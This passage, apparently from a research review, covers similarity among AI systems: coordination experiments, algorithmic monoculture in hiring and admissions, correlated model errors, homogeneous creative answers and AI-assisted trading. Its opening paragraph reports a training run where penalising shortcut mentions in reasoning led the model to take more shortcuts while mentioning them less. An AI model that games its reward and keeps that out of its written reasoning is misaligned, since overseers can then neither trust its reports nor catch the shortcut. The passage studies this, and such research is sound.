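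Training can also change what a model writes about its behaviour without improving the behaviour. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways of scoring well without properly doing the task) accidentally covered the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a similar run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

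Nothing suggests that the models in the coordination experiments had learned to hide their strategies, and they had no obvious reason to. But Google's example shows that what a model writes can change a lot without a similar change in what it does. The partner-identity test suggests the same on a smaller scale. When the prompt said that the partner was using a copy, many more texts in the coordination task were classified as Schelling salience, but the average agreement rate rose by less than 2 points.

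GPT-4o showed the opposite mismatch. It responded clearly to the incentives but wrote almost no reasoning, so analyzing its text would have revealed no strategy.

Researchers could test this more directly by replacing a passage that argues for an obscure city with one that argues for the most famous city, then letting the model continue from there. If the model still answered Ulaanbaatar, the argument did not determine its answer. Ballestero and colleagues note that an earlier study of collusion by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer established a causal link between what models wrote and what they did. Nobody has yet shown the same for tasks where the goal is to give matching or different answers.

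## Similarity among AI systems outside coordination games

Outside experiments, AI systems rank job applicants, suggest investments and answer ordinary questions, usually without a reward for matching or differing from one another. Their outputs may still be similar, and their users may gain or lose from that similarity. Evidence from these uses can therefore mix the systems' defaults with the users' responses to competition.

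### Two employers and one ranking

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that gives every user the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

Suppose one of three candidates is worth 10 to either firm and the other two are worth nothing. Each firm's own evaluator ranks the strong candidate first 60 per cent of the time and last otherwise, and the two firms' evaluators make mistakes independently. The algorithm ranks the strong candidate first 80 per cent of the time and last otherwise. The table shows a firm's expected earnings.

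| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 5.6 | 4.0 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both use it and earn 4.0, although they would have earned 4.2 with their own evaluators. When they share the algorithm, both miss the strong candidate whenever it makes a mistake, which is 20 per cent of the time. Separate evaluators are each less accurate, but both make a mistake at once only 16 per cent of the time.

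Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen under fairly general conditions, but the losses they calculate are mostly small. In one case with three candidates, the hires were worth about 4 per cent less than if both firms had used human evaluators. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm could expect 0.551 instead of 0.552. They also construct cases where the firms lost money overall although better hiring would have been profitable, and cases where sharing a ranking did no harm or even helped.

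Later models differ on how much this matters. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, found that firms can do much better with separate evaluations, even if these are much less accurate than the shared algorithm. But *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the losses are modest if firms can choose whether to adopt the algorithm, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models.

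A shared ranking can also combine separate opinions. In the example, a vendor could employ both firms' evaluators and rank one's favourite first and the other's second. Both firms would then use the same ranking and miss the strong candidate only 16 per cent of the time, the same rate as when they judged separately. They did worse with the earlier shared ranking because it relied on one opinion instead of two.

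Kleinberg and Raghavan's algorithm produces its ranking in the same way however many firms use it, so only the firms adjust to competition, by choosing whether to use it. If the algorithm in the example were right only 70 per cent of the time, a firm whose rival used it would earn 3.9 with its own evaluator and 3.5 with the algorithm. One firm would therefore use the algorithm and the other its own evaluator, and they would hire from different rankings.

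### Models that make the same mistakes

Real firms can choose between many language models, which would help keep their decisions independent if the models made different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this with multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Accurate models often agree because they are both right, so the researchers measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong.

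| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to share more mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. A firm that switches from one leading model to another may therefore gain less independence than it expects.

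Nobody rewarded these models for matching, so their shared mistakes are evidence of baseline similarity. But random choice is a weak benchmark, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose a question has three wrong answers, and 70 per cent of those who get it wrong choose one of them while 15 per cent choose each of the other two. Two independent wrong answers will then match 53.5 per cent of the time, rather than the 33 per cent expected from random choice. A match rate of 60 per cent is much less striking against that higher figure.

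*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows that estimates of excess agreement can fall almost to zero when researchers choose a different baseline, and that they also depend on which models and questions the researchers include. Experiments that change only the incentive largely avoid the choice of baseline, because they measure a change in agreement, which does not require deciding how much agreement is normal.

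### Applicants whom every model rejects

Kim and colleagues also asked 20 models from Meta, Mistral AI, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI to rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. They used the ratings to simulate firms that all had the same vacancy and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants.

If 20 firms each interviewed a random quarter of applicants, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. If all the firms used one ranking, they would interview the same quarter, and 75 per cent would get none. When each simulated firm used a randomly selected model, about 20 per cent got none, so the firms' choices were far from either independent or identical.

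Some of the exclusion comes from accurate decisions rather than shared mistakes. An applicant who is plainly unsuited to a job should expect rejection from every firm that judges accurately, even if the firms decide separately.

Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, studied exclusion more broadly by giving six prediction tasks to 50 language models, with four versions of the prompt. The models included commercial systems and open-source models with 1 billion to 141 billion parameters. They found that the models were clearly similar, but people were rarely excluded with no recourse. Changing the prompt also produced some variety in a single model's predictions.

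These results are compatible because a model can share many of another's mistakes and still accept someone the other rejects, and an applicant who can try more models is more likely to find one that does. Kim and colleagues' simulated firms were also strict, each rejecting three in four applicants.

Simulations don't show how similar outcomes are in actual use. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found that the same people often got the same outcome from different deployed systems, and that improving the models mostly did not change this. The researchers suspected that shared data and components partly explained the pattern, but they knew too little about the commercial systems to test it. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points to employers' reliance on the same vendors, which links an applicant's results across employers.

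### Open-ended answers

Language models can also resemble one another in their creative answers, not only in their mistakes. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) compared how a group of language models and a group of people responded to standard creativity tests. The models performed well individually, but their answers varied much less than people's. This remained true after the researchers accounted for possible close relationships between some models and for differences in how people and models structure their answers. They caution that a few tests cannot show that models are always this uniform when asked to be creative.

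Creativity tests favour uncommon ideas, so the finding resembles the way models agreed on Ulaanbaatar when choosing an obscure city. The resemblance is incomplete because a person taking a creativity test gains nothing by differing from a particular partner, and would score just as well if someone else had the same original idea.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave models open-ended requests written by real users. According to *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), they found that individual models repeated themselves and that different models gave similar responses. For one of their main examples, "Write a metaphor involving time", they reported that the responses fell into two clusters.

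Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined that example. They labelled what each response compared time to and applied several other methods, and none of these supported the description of two clusters. They also objected that Jiang and colleagues had used responses to unrelated prompts as their standard of comparison, which would make any two metaphors about time seem alike. They attribute much of the reported similarity to the models answering the same prompt, though some similarity remained after they accounted for this.

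Similarity also depends on whether researchers compare the content of responses or their wording. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used 25 measures and found that current models' responses are similar in content but differ in wording. Between 2024 and 2026, each model's responses became more similar to one another, but no more similar to those of other models. Prompts such as "name a city" avoid the problem of separating content from wording, because researchers only need to check whether two answers name the same city.

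The models in all these studies had no reason to match or differ from one another, so the results can reveal defaults but not strategic adjustment. Schaeffer and colleagues did find that changing the prompt reliably made responses more diverse, so a user can reduce similarity by asking for variety. But that finding doesn't show that a model would choose variety when it had an incentive to differ from another model.

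### Trading with and without a chatbot

Financial markets seem a better place to look for strategic adjustment, because traders have money at stake and, as Keynes observed, try to anticipate one another. Ballestero and colleagues cite a working paper by Cao, Wang and Yang, *When AI Fails* (2026), as field evidence that access to generative AI has produced algorithmic monoculture in cryptocurrency markets. According to its subtitle, the paper is a natural experiment, a study of a change that the researchers did not arrange.

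Studies of share trading have used chatbot outages as natural experiments. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* compares private investors' trading during ChatGPT outages with their trading at other times, in five-minute intervals. During outages, trading volume was 5.6 per cent lower and the number of trades was 6.3 per cent lower. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* also uses outages, to test a model in which chatbots bring more information into the market but cause traders to make the same mistakes. In that model, wider use makes the market more efficient up to a point and less efficient beyond it.

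A fall in volume suggests that investors use ChatGPT when they trade, but not that it makes them trade alike. The evidence for that would be stronger if traders were more likely to buy the same coins as each other when a chatbot was available than when it was not. If nothing else had changed, access to the chatbot would explain the difference.

Even then, access could have this effect in several ways. The chatbot might recommend the same coin to everybody who asked for a good investment, which would be a shared default. Traders might instead ask which coin other people were about to buy, which would make both the question and the answer strategic. Or a few traders might follow the chatbot's advice, and others who had never used it might notice the rising price and join in.

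An outage would interrupt all of these at once. It would not change the main incentive, since a trader who buys before the crowd can profit whether or not the chatbot is working. A natural experiment based on access can therefore show how much AI contributes to similar trading, but cannot by itself separate a shared default from traders' responses to one another.

### Employers who avoid each other's candidates

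Economic models of hiring make the incentive explicit. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, studied which candidates firms should interview when all firms see the same score for each one. The score is the probability that the candidate will pass an interview and receive an offer. A candidate with several offers accepts one at random.

Two firms can each interview one person. The best candidate has a 90 per cent chance of passing an interview, and the next best has a 60 per cent chance. If both firms interview the best candidate, and she would either pass both interviews or fail both, each firm has a 45 per cent chance of hiring her. If one firm switches to the second candidate, its chance of hiring rises to 60 per cent and its rival's rises to 90 per cent. The expected number of hires rises from 0.9 to 1.5.

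Firms acting in their own interests do not always produce the best overall result. If the second candidate's score were 0.4, neither firm would want to give up its 45 per cent chance of hiring the first, although pursuing different candidates would raise expected hires to 1.3.

When there are many firms and candidates, a strategic firm might interview candidates in the top tenth and the third tenth but skip the second tenth to avoid competition. Baek and colleagues found that such strategies help most when there are many firms and each can interview only a small share of the candidates. In the extreme case, ten strategic firms would make almost ten times as many hires as ten firms that all interviewed the top candidates, and almost as many as a central planner could arrange.

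To choose well, however, a firm needs to know how many rivals are interviewing each candidate. Baek and colleagues found that even in a simple choice between two groups of applicants, a firm might need hundreds of observations to learn which was better for it. They conclude that firms are unlikely to work this out from their own records, and that a shared hiring platform should tell them how much competition there is.

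In this model, the algorithm gives every firm the same scores, whether or not the firms compete strategically. Strategic competition changes only their interview lists. A researcher who saw the lists but not the scores might wrongly conclude that the firms were using different algorithms.

### Colleges that share a signal

Colleges can have a reason to differ even if they do not mind competition itself. Ballestero and colleagues suggest that the wish to avoid congestion or adverse selection may affect how similar decisions are, citing *When Colleges Compete* (2026), by Ali, Candelas and Shorrer, and the work of Baek and colleagues. In adverse selection, the students who accept a college's offer may be weaker as a group than all those it admitted, because other colleges have taken the best.

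Suppose that half of all applicants are strong and that everyone prefers College A to College B. Each college sets its own exam, which 80 per cent of strong applicants and 40 per cent of weak applicants pass. Two-thirds of those who pass B's exam are strong. But A admits everyone who passes its exam, so B can enrol only the students who passed B's exam and failed A's, and 40 per cent of those are strong.

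College B would do even worse if it used A's exam. Everyone who passed would go to A, leaving B to choose among students who had failed, of whom only 25 per cent are strong. B therefore gains from using a different exam, even though its exam is no more accurate than A's. A college that chose its admissions software for this reason would be adjusting strategically, but the software itself might only predict which students were strong.

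### Whether the model or its user adjusts

An employer can make its decisions less like its rivals' even if the model does not behave strategically. It can buy a different model, rewrite the prompt, raise the temperature or ignore the first few names on the list. Kim and colleagues describe a game that Raghavan analysed, in which players benefit from being accurate and from being different. In this game, a player may do better with a higher temperature, or a model that its competitors do not use, than with the most accurate model.

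The model itself adjusts only if its output changes because of information it has about the competition. For example, an employer might always ask a model to recommend the candidate the employer has the best chance of hiring, and include the number of rival firms that use the same model. The model has adjusted if a larger number leads it to recommend a less obvious candidate. If it still recommends the same person and the employer decides to interview someone else, only the employer has adjusted.

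Some cases involve both. An employer might tell the model to avoid candidates whom rivals are likely to want. The employer has decided to differ, but the model still has to predict which candidates the rivals will want, and it may predict badly if the rivals' models reason in the same way.

The controlled experiments showed that language models can adjust their answers when a prompt describes the reward for matching or differing. A model that screens résumés may never receive such a description, so it could rank candidates as though there were only one employer even when its user faces strong competition from other employers.

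### Observing the same systems under different rewards

To separate defaults from responses to incentives in the field, researchers would need to observe the same systems while the reward for matching or differing changed. A website where clients hire freelance designers could provide such a test. If designers can take any number of small jobs, two clients who choose the same designer both succeed. Limiting each designer to one job at a time would reward clients for choosing differently, because one of the two would otherwise have to look elsewhere. A discount for clients who share a designer would reward them for matching.

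The website could introduce these rules in randomly selected markets and leave the others unchanged. It would have to assign whole markets to each rule, since a client who switches designers affects the chances of every other client in the same market. The unchanged markets would show how often clients agreed by default.

Researchers would also need a record of each prompt, the model's recommendation and the client's final choice. If recommendations stayed the same under the new rule but clients chose differently, the clients would have adjusted. If the recommendations changed, the researchers could rerun the recorded prompts on the same version of the model, changing only the sentence that described the rule. This would show whether the model had responded to the rule or the clients had rewritten their prompts.

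Keeping the version fixed matters because models' similarity can change from one generation to the next. If a website introduced a limit in 2024 and researchers measured agreement again in 2026, they might mistake the effect of a new model for a response to the limit.

A similar study of cryptocurrency traders would need records of what they asked a chatbot, what it answered and what they bought, before and after a change in the reward for buying what others buy. Public trading data contain only the purchases, and the companies that run the chatbots hold the questions and answers.
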